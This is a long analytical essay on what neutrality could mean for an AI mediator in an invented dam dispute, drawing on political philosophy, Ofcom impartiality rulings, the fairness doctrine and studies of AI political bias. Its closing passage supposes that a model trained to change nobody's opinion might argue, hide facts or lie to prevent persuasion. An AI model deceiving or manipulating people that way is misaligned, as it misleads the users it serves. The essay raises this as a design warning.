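Ackerman's 1980 rule avoids much of this criticism because it restricts only the person holding power. In a mediation, it would apply to the mediator and leave the parties free to say that the river is sacred. The mediator could report that claim without weakening it, but could not base its own decisions on endorsing or rejecting it. Conversational restraint by the parties is much harder to defend in a value dispute, since it would keep them from discussing the dispute itself.

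### Effects and baselines

Joseph Raz, a leading critic of neutrality, defined it very strictly. In the passages Iwasa quotes, people are neutral only if they can affect the parties' fortunes, help or hinder all the parties equally, and act as they do because the effect is equal. Raz called this "principled neutrality". When the effect is equal but the person acted for another reason, he called it "by-product neutrality".

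Raz also distinguished a person's chances of living by the ideal they already hold from the likelihood that people will adopt one ideal over another. A mediator can affect both. Opening with compensation might make it harder for the ten to get what they want, and might also persuade undecided neighbours to think of the river in terms of money.

Whether the opening is neutral in effect depends on what one compares it with. Suppose somebody could predict how likely each party's main demand is to appear in the final group statement, and found these invented figures:

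| Opening subject | Farmers' demand | The ten's demand |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 60% | 20% |
| What the river means | 50% | 40% |
| The hydrology report | 50% | 10% |

Opening on compensation is neutral compared with opening on the hydrology report, because it raises both parties' chances by ten percentage points. Compared with opening on what the river means, it favors the farmers, raising their chances by ten points and halving those of the ten. Raz argued that there are always different baselines that lead to conflicting judgements, and no rational grounds for preferring one.

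His example was Uruguay during a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Uruguay had no relations with either country, but suppose it could have sold them a product that both used and only one was short of. If not selling it counts as hindering the country with the shortage, neutrality would oblige Uruguay to start supplying one side in a war, which most people would call a breach of neutrality. Wojciech Sadurski replied that the baseline is what the warring countries could rationally expect, including who their suppliers were. Iwasa answers that rational expectations vary with people's assumptions. They might well vary at the dam, where the farmers may have come expecting to talk about water and money, and the ten about the river.

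Equalising effects is even harder with more parties. Iwasa imagines two people who want different amounts of a good, −4 and 6. The state can be neutral by supplying 1, which is equally far from both. But if a third person wants 1, no amount is equally far from all three. Supplying 1,000 would make the distances nearly equal in proportion (1,004, 994 and 999), but nobody wants 1,000.

Equal effects can also be unfair. In a case that Raz took from Alan Montefiore, two children quarrel and each asks their father for support. If he stays out, or helps both equally, the older and stronger child wins. Raz concluded that neutrality and fairness are different. By his definition, a mediator who helps a hesitant speaker would be giving up neutrality for fairness.

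Lister (2015), in *Neutrality as a Basis for Minority Cultural Rights*, thinks critics dismiss neutrality of effect too quickly. He says nobody has ever believed in guaranteeing equal outcomes regardless of what people choose to do. Laws against assault benefit the weak more than the strong, but they aren't biased, because a world where the strong may hit people is the wrong baseline. On this view, a mediator could meet a standard of equal effect if somebody first chose a baseline and gave independent reasons for it, since the figures in the table can't justify the choice.

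### Treatment

Patten himself proposes neutrality of treatment, in which the state equalises what it puts in and lets the results differ. A philanthropist following this rule would give two worthy projects the same amount of money, rather than giving each whatever it needs to be about as successful as the other. Likewise, a town that opens a field to any team sport treats softball and cricket players equally, even if there are too few cricketers to ever play a game.

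As a single act, the question about compensation fails this test, even though every group heard it at the same moment. Patten also discusses a town that builds an expensive lacrosse facility out of general taxes and builds nothing comparable for anyone else. Anybody may use the facility, but it still favours people who like lacrosse. A discussion of compensation similarly favours people whose losses money can replace, even if it is open to everyone in the valley.

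Patten describes three ways for a state to treat people equally, and each suggests a different agenda for the meeting. Under "privatisation", the state sets general rules and otherwise stays out, so the mediator could give each group half an hour to use as it likes. Under "generic entanglement", the state provides things that almost everyone values, such as a fire service, so the mediator could open with the hydrology report. Under "evenhandedness", the state provides each group with something comparable of its own, as when a town with a skateboard park also builds a swimming pool. The mediator could then keep compensation as the first subject and make what money can't replace the second, with equal time for each.

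Lister doubts that equal inputs are a sufficient standard. In his version of the philanthropist's problem, the choice is between two school associations, one in a rich neighbourhood that can easily raise money and one in a poor neighbourhood that can't. Giving both the same sum may not treat them as equals. To know whether it does, we need a theory of justice that specifies which equalities matter. In the dam case, giving each of the ten half an hour may not treat them equally, because some of them speak through an interpreter.

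Patten's account of neutrality also depends on a baseline. In a 2014 book, he wrote that the state must be equally accommodating "relative to an appropriate baseline", which he defined as a fair opportunity for self-determination, meaning a fair chance to pursue the conception of the good one actually holds. Lister points out that someone else could substitute a fair opportunity to flourish, as defined by their own theory of flourishing, and still claim to treat everybody equally.

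Patten had already conceded part of this in 2012. He wrote that neutrality of treatment belongs to a view of justice that gives people fair shares of resources rather than equal success, and that it "stands or falls" with that view. Someone specifying a mediator could accept this dependence. They would have to define the resources (speaking time, follow-up questions, space in the draft) and a fair share of them, but an auditor could then measure them.

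Neutrality of treatment also doesn't account for the mediator's reasons. A mediator that gave every group half an hour because it held all their values in equal contempt would still count as neutral, so it makes sense to require neutral reasons as well.

| Definition | Does opening with compensation pass? | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Yes, if the log is accurate | Evidence that the mediator wanted one side to gain |
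| Justification | Yes, if the reason is only a prediction | The mediator keeps to its plan after learning that one group won't discuss money |
| Effect | Only against some baselines | A defended choice of baseline |
| Treatment | No, taken as a single act | Equal time for what money can't replace |

*Neutrality, Political* argues that the choice between neutral reasons and equal impact must reflect the values that justify neutrality. Those who want neutrality because it shows respect for people will care most about reasons, while those who want it to give everyone a fair chance will care more about treatment, and perhaps effects. If a specification contains only "the mediator shall be neutral", the auditor has to guess which kind of neutrality to check.

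### The case against neutrality as such

Some philosophers, called perfectionists, reject all four definitions. They hold that some ways of living are objectively better than others and that the state may encourage the better ones. Raz was a perfectionist, and in *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, Wall credits him with combining perfectionism with liberalism, which people had usually seen as its opposite.

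Raz argues that choosing freely makes a life better only if some of the options are worth choosing, so a state that cares about autonomy has reason to keep good options available and no reason to protect worthless ones. He adds that strict neutrality would endanger "many cherished aspects of our culture". George Sher argues that governments may try to promote the good just as private individuals may, and that neutrality is neither necessary nor sufficient for social stability or for preventing abuses of power.

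In *Liberal neutrality on the good: An autopsy*, Richard Arneson imagines a state that receives a windfall and uses it to subsidise opera at no cost to taxpayers. If opera is valuable, it is hard to see what the objection to the subsidy could be.

Patten replies that the subsidy may still hurt loyal fans of musicals. If it draws some people from musicals to opera, tickets for musicals may become more expensive and the shows worse. Most perfectionist policies have this problem on a larger scale. People whose tastes don't change share the cost of the policy, get nothing from it, and find their own way of life harder to keep up because others have left it. Still, he accepts that a small subsidy might be right if it saved opera from vanishing. He and his opponents therefore agree that neutrality can give way to other considerations, but disagree about whether the state has a standing reason to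 be neutral, so that every departure needs a justification.

Critics also say that neutrality itself takes a side. Michael Perry, whom Iwasa quotes, argued that nobody can give a neutral justification for neutral politics. Patten agrees that his own justification isn't neutral but doesn't think it has to be. For example, the United States might stay neutral between Denmark and Norway to keep its friendship with Sweden. Although that reason isn't neutral, the United States would still be neutral between Denmark and Norway.

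A perfectionist mediator at the dam might decide that a free river is more valuable than cheap power and run the meeting to favor the river. But not every perfectionist would approve. Wall has suggested that when people in a society hold ideals that are all worthwhile and can't be ranked by reason, a state that promotes the good should be neutral between them. Farming a valley and revering its river are plausible examples of such ideals.

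A perfectionist could let the mediator discourage a view that is worthless but harmless, while most defenders of neutrality would object. The two sides have less to argue about when a view is harmful, because Patten excludes conceptions of the good that are hostile to other people's self-determination from neutral treatment. A farmer who wanted to bar the ten from voting, for example, could not demand neutral treatment for that idea. Among the commitments he does protect, Patten gives extra weight to those that people experience as non-negotiable, above all religious ones. He would therefore take a slight to the ten more seriously than a similar slight to households worried about their bills.

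### From the state to the mediator

These arguments apply to a mediator only if their premises hold for it, and the premise about coercion is the least likely to hold. Larmore argued that people can think and act on reasons, and that respecting them means insisting that coercive or political principles be as justifiable to them as to us. A mediator in an ordinary dispute forces nobody to do anything, so this argument doesn't apply to it. The dam case is different if the authorities have promised to carry out the winning text. A mediator that writes the candidate texts and picks the winner is then part of a coercive decision process, and Larmore's argument applies to that process.

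Patten's argument from fairness applies more easily to mediators. He objects to a state that takes resources from everyone and spends them on some people's pursuits. A mediator collects no taxes, but it divides limited time, attention and space in a shared text among the parties. Patten says this reason for neutrality does not apply to private individuals in the same way, but a mediator works on behalf of all the parties, which makes it more like an official than a private individual.

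Philosophers also disagree about whether influence without force needs justifying. Jeremy Waldron argued that it does, because deliberately changing people's options to guide their choices can be manipulative and insults them by treating them as unable to decide on the merits. Sher answered that every government shapes its citizens' preferences, intentionally or not, and that doing it on purpose does not reduce their autonomy any further.

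Both arguments apply to a mediator, which has to put some subject first. The AI facilitators that Parisi and colleagues tested could not compel anyone, yet they changed how much money some charities received. Sher's answer defeats the demand that a mediator have no influence, but it doesn't show that the mediator may use its influence for one side or keep quiet about how it chose the order of subjects. Ronald Dworkin's position gives another reason for care. He accepted that other people's examples and exhortations will always influence us, but wanted those influences to grow out of the free decisions of millions of people. One language model chairing thousands of meetings would fit poorly with that, even if it never pressured anyone.

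An essay in Liberal Currents argues in the opposite direction, from mediator to state. It starts with a marriage therapist, who probably has a private opinion about which spouse is right but sets it aside to do the job. If the therapist takes one spouse's side, the other may feel ganged up on, and the relationship the couple came to save gets worse. The essay then argues that the state should protect relations between citizens in a similar way. If this is right, a mediator's duty of neutrality follows from what the parties came for and doesn't depend on any theory of the state.

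Consent is easier to get in mediation than in government. One version of state neutrality allows a government to promote a conception of the good if those under its authority consent, which will hardly ever happen in a country of millions but can happen among six people in a room. Members of a congregation could ask for a mediator that puts scripture first, and this would wrong nobody. A mediator's neutrality is therefore a default that the parties can waive, as long as each is free to say no. The ten at the dam are not really free to refuse, because if they reject the mediator, the other 90 residents can hold the vote without them.

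## Neutrality as broadcasting regulators define it

To judge whether a programme broke the rules, a broadcasting regulator has to decide how much neutrality is enough, a question philosophers can leave open. In the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom makes this decision and can fine a television channel for taking sides. It requires due impartiality, which means fairness between views to a degree suited to the subject.

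### What "due" means

*Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025) reproduces and explains the impartiality rules in Section Five of Ofcom's Broadcasting Code. A broadcaster is impartial if it doesn't take sides. Its impartiality must also be "due", meaning suited to the topic and the kind of programme, so it doesn't have to divide time equally or represent every argument. How much impartiality is due also depends on the channel, the audience's likely expectations, and how clearly the broadcaster has told people what kind of programme they are about to see. Less impartiality is due in a historical drama than in a documentary about a current controversy.

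The BBC must follow these rules as well as its own. *Section 2* of its editorial guidelines, on impartiality, uses "due" in almost the same sense, though the BBC's *Guidance* (2025) describes the guidelines as more demanding than Ofcom's Code.

Under the *Broadcasting Act 1990*, the regulator of the time had to make clear that due impartiality did not require "absolute neutrality on every issue or detachment from fundamental democratic principles". So a presenter could assume that the ten people who hold the river sacred should have a vote on the dam.

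The duty gets stricter as the subject gets more important:

| What the programme covers | What the broadcaster must do | Where the balance may come |
|---|---|---|
| News | Report with due accuracy and due impartiality | Usually in the report itself, sometimes in linked reports on successive days |
| Political controversy or current policy, on television and national radio | Preserve due impartiality | In the programme or across a series |
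| A *major* controversy or policy, on the same services | Also include "an appropriately wide range of significant views" and give them due weight | In the programme or in clearly linked and timely ones |
| Political controversy or current policy, on local radio | Avoid undue prominence for any person's or body's views | Across everything the station broadcasts on the subject |

A major matter is usually of national importance, but it can also be of similar importance within a smaller broadcast area. The dam would be a major matter for a channel that served only the valley.

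Ofcom doesn't define a "significant" view. Its example is a state whose policies are the subject of the controversy, which suggests that a view can be significant because of what its holders have at stake as well as how many people hold it. A broadcaster may debate such a view but must not include it merely to dismiss it.

Ofcom also treats presenters and owners differently. The chair of a discussion programme may express an opinion about the dam if the programme or series adequately represents the alternatives, but the company that holds the licence may not express one at all. GB News, a UK news channel, broke this rule in 2023 by campaigning on air to protect the use of cash. In AI mediation, the developer and the organiser are in roughly the owner's position.

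### Balance over a series

A one-sided programme can comply with Ofcom's impartiality rules if another programme balances it. Both must cover the same or related issues, air within an appropriate period and be aimed at a similar audience. For example, Ofcom is unlikely to accept a 3 a.m. reply to an 8 p.m. programme. The broadcaster should normally tell viewers on air that the programmes are linked. In a 2020 case brought by the operator of the Russian channel RT, the High Court explained that viewers would otherwise know about the other programmes only by chance.

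An AI mediator could use this approach by writing a separate summary for each group in the valley. Each summary would have to mention the others, because a councillor who received only the farmers' summary would not otherwise know that three more existed. If residents vote on a single group statement, that statement has to be balanced on its own, because no later text will follow it.

### From two sides to many

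In 2007 the BBC Trust, which then governed the BBC, published *From Seesaw to Wagon Wheel*. For decades broadcasters had thought of impartiality as a seesaw with two opposing sides, such as Labour and the Conservatives or a union and an employer. The report argued that Britain now had too many cultures, beliefs and identities for this model. It proposed instead the "wagon wheel" from televised cricket, a diagram with lines of different lengths running in different directions to show where a batter has hit the ball.

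In the dam case, a seesaw would have "keep" on one end and "remove" on the other. The 15 households would probably be on the farmers' end, since both groups use what the dam provides, although the households ranked Fast first because it came with help on their bills. The ten would be on the conservationists' end, although they don't share the conservationists' reasons.

The wheel describes the valley better, but it is harder to audit than equal time for two sides, which anyone can check with a stopwatch. With the wheel, somebody must first decide which views to include and how much weight each should get.

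### The American fairness doctrine

The fairness doctrine, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted in 1949, once required American stations to spend a reasonable amount of time on controversial issues of public importance and to give contrasting views a reasonable opportunity on air. Ofcom's Code doesn't contain the first of these duties, and its rule about significant views applies only once a broadcaster takes up a subject. The FCC hardly ever enforced the duty to cover such issues, but in 1976 it ruled against a West Virginia radio station that had ignored strip mining, a pressing local issue.

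The best-known case began in 1964, when a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled for the FCC. It reasoned that because there were fewer frequencies than people who wanted to broadcast, the government could make licence holders share theirs, and that the rights of viewers and listeners came first.

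The broadcasters had warned that such rules would make them avoid controversy. The Court thought this speculative, but by 1985 the FCC agreed with them. A station that ran an hour against a dam might have to give an hour to the dam's supporters and pay lawyers to argue about it, while a station that played records risked almost nothing. The FCC also believed that cable and new stations had ended the scarcity, and it abolished the doctrine in 1987, shortly after President Reagan vetoed a bill to make it law.

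The evidence for this chilling effect is mixed. The FCC relied heavily on accounts from broadcasters, who wanted to be rid of the rule. The economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa later found that news and talk formats spread quickly on AM radio after 1987, as would be expected if the rule had discouraged them. But music was moving to FM then, so AM stations needed something else to broadcast.

Whatever happened in radio, a strict duty of balance could easily give an AI mediator an incentive to avoid controversy. It could comply by leaving everything contentious out of its summary. No group would get more space than another, but the residents would learn little beyond the fact that the valley values its river. A specification therefore needs the first American duty, to cover controversial issues, as well as the second, to present contrasting views on them.

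### False balance

False balance means presenting a weakly supported factual claim as the equal of a well supported one. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004) measured it in a random sample of 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explained it. Another 35% mentioned both but emphasised the human contribution. The rest split almost evenly between those that stressed doubt and those that presented only the human contribution.

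Climate scientists were far from evenly divided, so the typical article would have misinformed its readers even though it gave both sides roughly equal space. The Boykoffs could call this balance false only because they could check it against a benchmark from outside the newspapers, the conclusions of scientific assessments. Maxwell Boykoff later found that this kind of balance had largely disappeared from leading American papers by 2006.

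In 2011 the BBC Trust published a review of the BBC's science coverage by the geneticist Steve Jones. He thought the coverage was generally good but the approach to impartiality was "over-rigid", because programmes gave undue attention to marginal opinions on subjects such as climate change and the MMR vaccine. He illustrated the problem with an imagined debate in which a mathematician says that two and two make four, an activist insists on five, and the presenter concludes that the answer is about four and a half.

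Due weight is the remedy. Ofcom now treats the scientific principles behind human-caused global warming as broadly settled. To judge whether another matter is settled, broadcasters may consider independent reports, whether science has established it, and whether established political parties or major scientific institutions appear to challenge it. The mention of parties is odd because, although a party can reopen a policy question at any time, its denial doesn't weaken a well-supported finding.

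### Where the remedy stops

Suppose nine out of ten studies predict that salmon would return if the dam were removed. A summary that quoted one scientist on each side would be falsely balanced. A better summary would report what the nine found and mention that one study disagrees.

Studies can't establish how much the sacredness of the river should count against irrigation. Writing that "there is no evidence that the river is sacred" treats a value as a factual claim that has failed a test. Evidence can still correct the factual claims inside an argument about values. If a farmer says that removing the dam would empty every well in the valley, a hydrologist can check, but the parties still have to decide what matters more.

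Part of the broadcasting guidance is risky if a mediator applies it to values. Ofcom says that a broadcaster need not always present a view that is inconsistent with established fact *or* at odds with the established view of the majority. The BBC told its staff in an earlier edition of its guidelines that minority views should not necessarily get the same weight as the prevailing consensus. Deferring to consensus works for hydrology, where agreement among experts is evidence, but the fact that 90 residents don't think the river is sacred is not evidence that it isn't. Ofcom partly guards against this elsewhere in its guidance by warning that a matter can remain controversial even when most of the audience agrees about it.

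Due weight in a value dispute must therefore be based on something else, whether that is the size of each group, what each group stands to lose, or the principle that every group has an equal claim.

### How regulators find a breach

Most cases start with complaints. If Ofcom investigates, it reviews the programme's content, asks the broadcaster for comments, sends it a preliminary view, considers the reply and publishes a decision. Complaints are a good way to find out about a bad programme but a poor way to measure bias, because their number depends on who was watching, who bothers to write and how many people belong to the affected community.

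A ruling on a single programme also can't establish tilt, because tilt has to be repeatable. Researchers look for it by counting across many programmes. Under its rule for local radio, Ofcom already considers how often a viewpoint appears across all of a station's programmes. For a BBC Trust review in 2013, researchers at Cardiff University coded who spoke in coverage of immigration, religion and the European Union, and found that party politicians made up around half of the sources.

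Counting sources would miss an assumption that every source shares. The BBC also commissions thematic reviews, in which outsiders examine its coverage of one subject over many months. Michael Blastland and Andrew Dilnot reviewed its coverage of tax, public spending and debt in a report published in 2023, and found no consistent favouritism towards a party. But some journalists seemed to assume that government debt was simply bad, without realising that anyone could reasonably disagree. This is the reverse of false balance, because it presents a contested judgement as fact.

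### The *People's Forum* ruling

On 12 February 2024, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, spent an hour on GB News answering live questions from an audience of undecided voters. A polling company had chosen the audience, and neither Sunak nor the channel knew the questions in advance. After 547 complaints, Ofcom concluded in *People's Forum* (2024) that the programme had broken the impartiality rules on major matters.

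GB News argued that at least 14 of the 15 questions were bluntly critical of Sunak, his party or his plans. Ofcom accepted that many were critical but not that criticism amounts to an opposing view. One audience member asked why Sunak was so adamant about sending migrants to Rwanda when public documents showed that the policy wasn't working. That is a hard question, but viewers couldn't learn from it what another party would do instead. The audience had no chance to follow up, and the presenter said on air that he was "not meant to really interject".

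Sunak repeatedly brought up Labour's policies. Ofcom didn't count this as including Labour's views, because he was criticizing the policies and nobody answered him. For example, he complained that Labour had blocked a change to environmental rules that would have allowed 100,000 new homes. Labour had explained its reasons in public, but viewers heard none of them.

The channel's other defence was that Keir Starmer, the Labour leader, would get a programme of his own, but he hadn't agreed to one. At the end of the broadcast the presenter said the channel was "hoping" he would accept, and a week later Labour was still considering the offer. Ofcom ruled that a programme that might never happen couldn't balance one that had already aired. Politicians can decline to take part without preventing a programme from going ahead, but the broadcaster must then include the missing view another way, such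 as by summarising their public statements or putting those statements to the guest as questions.

Ofcom fined GB News £100,000 in October 2024, and the channel lost its High Court challenge on 4 December 2026. RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026) reports that Mrs Justice Collins Rice found the channel should have made other arrangements in case Labour didn't take part. GB News is considering an appeal.

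Ofcom compared what the programme contained with what the rule required. It didn't need to show that GB News meant to help Sunak or that he gained any votes. Due impartiality in practice is therefore closest to what Patten calls neutrality of treatment, with "due" as the baseline. Enforcement is also slow. The judgment came almost 34 months after the broadcast and more than two years after the election, so a mediator whose text goes to a vote next week needs a check before publication.

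### Disputes over the rules

GB News had won an earlier case before the same judge. Ofcom had found breaches in two programmes in which Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative MP, presented news. *High Court overturns Ofcom's decisions on breach of due impartiality rules* (Wilkins, 2025) reports that the court quashed both decisions in February 2025. Ofcom's Code restricts politicians from presenting news *programmes*, but Rees-Mogg had read out breaking news within a current affairs show. Ofcom (2025) withdrew three more decisions against the channel and proposed a wider restriction. *Ofcom backs away from change to rule over politicians acting as presenters* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that broadcasters feared a "de facto ban" on politicians as presenters, and that in October Ofcom kept the rule and changed the guidance instead.

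Under the new guidance, the fact that a politician read the news in another kind of programme may be highly relevant to whether there was a breach, but Ofcom must consider the whole context before it finds one. Mediators' codes are stricter about such ties, and require a mediator with a serious conflict of interest to withdraw even if nothing has gone wrong. If the farmers' irrigation company had paid for the AI mediator, an auditor from the mediation tradition could fail it for that alone, while one following Ofcom would still have to find a fault in the text.

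Critics on the other side think Ofcom is too lenient. Painter (2026), in *Politician Presenters*, found that the UK is an outlier in Europe in letting serving politicians present news and current affairs. Barnett (2026), in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, calls it remarkable that Ofcom's new chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs he would encourage two prominent critics to set up "a left-wing version of GB News". If Cheshire was serious, he was describing balance between channels, but the High Court held in the RT case that each broadcaster must achieve balance within the programme itself or in linked ones. A judge has allowed another challenge, to Ofcom's refusal to investigate TalkTV over its coverage of transgender issues, according to *WIN* (2026) by Good Law Project, the campaign group bringing the case.

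The BBC's new guidelines, which took effect in September 2025, list impartiality before accuracy, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*. Two months later its director-general resigned over a documentary that had spliced together separate parts of a speech by Donald Trump. The splice would have been inaccurate whoever was speaking. Michael Prescott, the former BBC adviser whose memo started the dispute, also thought the BBC should have taken an "equally aggressive" look at Kamala Harris. Prospect's *The BBC has bigger impartiality problems than its coverage of Trump* rejects this as a bizarre idea of equivalence. Prescott's criticism would be fair if the BBC habitually scrutinised one side's candidates harder for similar conduct. But if Harris's conduct wasn't similar to Trump's, a matching film about her would have been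 false balance.

### What a broadcasting regulator would check at the dam

Suppose the AI mediator sends the valley's council this summary:

> Residents disagree about the dam. Farmers depend on the reservoir, and removal would threaten their livelihoods. Conservationists claim that salmon would return, but farmers dispute this. Some opponents of the dam also mention the river's cultural significance.

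A regulator would start by listing the significant views and would notice that the households on cheap power are missing. The ten are included, but "cultural significance" is not the view they hold, and the farmers could agree to it without conceding anything. Ofcom's Code forbids misrepresenting views in this way.

Only the farmers get to answer the other side. Their fear for their livelihoods is also stated as fact, while the conservationists' point about the salmon is called a "claim". Nine out of ten studies support that claim, so "farmers dispute this" is also false balance.

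After *People's Forum*, the developer would gain little by replying that none of the ten accepted an interview, because the mediator could have used what the community had already said in public. A second report explaining what the river means to the ten would count only if the developer had definitely arranged it and this summary told the council to expect it.

A version that met these objections might read:

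> Farmers say that removing the dam would take away their irrigation water. Households that rely on its cheap power fear higher bills, though they would accept removal if somebody paid the difference. Conservationists want the river to run freely, and nine of ten studies predict that salmon would return. Members of the Indigenous community hold the river sacred and say that no payment could make up for the dam.

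The farmers are 45 of the 100 residents and get 14 of the 71 words, while the ten get 20. If the farmers complained, a regulator would reply that due impartiality doesn't require equal space and that their view is included in terms they would recognise. But the regulator couldn't work out from the Code how many words the farmers should get.

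## Which definitions an AI mediator can meet

A standard of neutrality is of little use if no AI system can meet it. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI cannot achieve true political neutrality, defined as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. The paper is about chatbots, but most AI mediators run on the same models. Its argument rests on several premises, each of which challenges a different idea of neutrality.

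### The impossibility argument

Fisher and colleagues start from the claim that nobody can respond to a political topic without taking some position. Even neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. An AI mediator that listens to all four groups at the dam has assumed that all four deserve a hearing, so it has already rejected the view of a farmer who thinks the ten should have no say. No mediator can be free of values, but one can still be neutral between keeping the dam and removing it, because the belief that everyone deserves a hearing supports neither. Fisher and colleagues concede something similar near the end of their paper, where they allow that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept that it rests on values such as tolerance.

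They also argue that the political centre is a position like any other. In the dam dispute, Slow is the conservationists' first choice and the households' last, even though it looks like the natural compromise between keeping the dam and removing it within two years. A mediator that always drafted the middle option would often favour one party. This is a good argument against always choosing the middle option, but mediators' codes, Ofcom's rules and Patten's four definitions don't require that.

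They say a mediator can't avoid taking sides by doing nothing, because inaction favours the stronger side. They cite Iwasa, whose account of Raz supports only the weaker claim that helping and not helping can each be neutral or non-neutral. Inaction favours whoever would have won anyway. If the AI mediator stays silent, the dam stays, which suits the farmers. If a court had already ordered the dam's removal, the same silence would suit the ten, even though they are the smallest group in the valley. Either way, a mediator can't achieve neutrality of effect by abstaining, but it could still be neutral in aim and justification if its reason for staying silent didn't rank anyone's values.

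The technical premise is that models learn from text and ratings that people produced, and both carry political bias. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief by members of the same team, adds that developers make many decisions about data and responses, each of which can introduce more bias. The output also varies at random, so a model that is neutral on average could still give a biased answer.

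*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence of such bias. In the study, 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 divisive policy issues, and the researchers scored their approval from 0 to 1. GPT 5.4's default answers averaged 0.72 among people on the more liberal side of an issue and 0.60 among people on the more conservative side. When the researchers told the same model to write a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs, the averages were 0.69 and 0.68. The model had the same training in both cases, so biased training doesn't have to produce an equally biased text. Averages can also hide bias on individual issues. Grok's default answers averaged 0.61 and 0.60, but they leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others.

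Given the technical premise, no one can guarantee that every output will be free of bias. This matters in the valley because it gets only one group statement, and it would be little comfort to the ten that the next valley's statement might lean the other way. But tilt is a repeatable difference, so a developer can measure and reduce it. Neutrality of treatment and due impartiality can still serve as standards if they include a stated tolerance.

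Finally, Fisher and colleagues argue that nobody can tell for certain whether a mediator has been neutral, because effects are uncertain and nobody can fully discern another's intentions. This limits what an auditor can prove about aims and effects, but it doesn't show that neutral aims are impossible. Human mediators have the same problem. Standards based on content mostly avoid this problem, as the *People's Forum* ruling showed. Neutrality of justification is harder to audit, because an auditor can examine the reason a language model gives for a choice, but that reason may not be what produced the choice.

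### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues think developers should still try to approximate neutrality, and they quote Raz's remark that it "can be a matter of degree". But according to Iwasa, Raz argued that we can neither achieve neutrality nor approximate it. Fisher and colleagues' eight techniques make more sense as separate standards than as closer or looser approximations of a single ideal.

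In their notation, M is an AI system, x is the input, and M(x) is the output.

| Technique | Formal definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | M(x) = ∅ | The output has no content |
| Avoidance | dist(M(x), y*) > k | The output is further than a distance k in meaning from a direct answer, y* |
| Reasonable pluralism | M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ} | The output contains all m reasonable viewpoints |
| Output transparency | M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)} | An output with bias i comes with a description of that bias |
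| Uniform neutrality | M(x given K) ≈ M(x given L) | The output stays about the same when background information, such as who is asking, changes from K to L |
| Reflective neutrality | For every user Uⱼ, use Mⱼ | A user with bias j gets a system with the same bias |
| System transparency | Mᵢ with B(i) | A system with bias i comes with a description of that bias |
| Neutrality through diversity | Var(M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)) > k | The outputs of the n available systems vary by more than k |

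Refusal and avoidance defeat the purpose of a mediator. Fisher and colleagues illustrate avoidance with a model that is asked how much of a budget should go to schools and replies that schools serve students between the ages of 5 and 18. A mediator that answered this way might tell the valley only that its dam holds back water, which would not help the sides reach an agreement. The paper rates both refusal and avoidance as fair, which is true in the sense that neither gives one side more than another.

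A drafting system can also end up avoiding contested issues even if nobody chose that. Tessler and colleagues warn that if developers simply expanded the Habermas Machine to large groups and optimised for endorsement, it might write short, bland statements with little substance.

The operator of an AI mediator should refuse a case only if tests show a bias the operator can't fix, just as a human mediator who can't be impartial should decline. The operator should refuse early, while the parties can still find someone else.

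Reasonable pluralism is easier for a mediator to meet than for a chatbot, because a mediator usually has a list of parties, while a chatbot must work out which views on a topic like abortion are reasonable. In the valley, m is at least four. Reasonable pluralism best suits summaries, because a group statement must do more than list viewpoints.

Presenting a range of viewpoints can also go too far. Fisher and colleagues tested several models, now old, on questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, to which they wanted plain answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a range of viewpoints 68.8% of the time. That figure is rough, because another model labelled the responses and two human annotators who checked a small sample reached 75% agreement. But a mediator with this habit might present a proposal to bar the ten from voting as just another perspective on the dam.

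Under uniform neutrality, a mediator gives the same output whoever is speaking. An auditor can check this with a swap test, which changes only the speaker's label. But a mediator could pass and still favor one side. If it changed "sacred" to "culturally significant" no matter who wrote it, only the ten would lose anything, because only they call the river sacred. Strict uniformity can also conflict with the duty to help weaker speakers, because a mediator that ignores a speaker's use of an interpreter won't give them more time.

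Transparency is a useful supplement for a mediator. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would show a system's leanings on several dimensions and the sources of its bias. For the dam, the operator could publish the mediator's instructions, its funding, and how accurately it predicts each group's preferences. But disclosure doesn't remove the slant from a statement residents vote on, and Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models can influence people's political decisions even when people know about the bias.

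The other two techniques have narrower uses. Reflective neutrality takes its name from therapists who repeat a patient's thought back to them. It would suit a private interview, where the mediator has to show that it understands a party. It can't produce a shared text, because every group would get its own version. Neutrality through diversity relies on people comparing many systems, while a dispute usually has one mediator. An organiser could have several models with different leanings write the candidate statements, but the formula measures only how much the outputs differ, so ten texts could vary widely on irrigation and power bills without any of them mentioning that the river is sacred.

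### Why zero persuasion is the wrong target

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), by Berkeley researcher Jonathan Stray, explains why requiring a mediator to change nobody's opinion would go wrong. The paper starts from an experiment that Yujin Potter and colleagues ran in early 2024, in which people of all political orientations talked about politics with language models. Afterwards, they were more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. The researchers had not told the models to persuade anyone, although they had asked them to include their "own subjective thoughts".

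A developer could repeat the experiment many times, adjusting the model after each round until voting intentions barely shifted. But this training would penalise every change of mind, whatever the reason. The resulting model would try to stop people from changing their minds, and might argue with them, hide important facts or even lie to do so.

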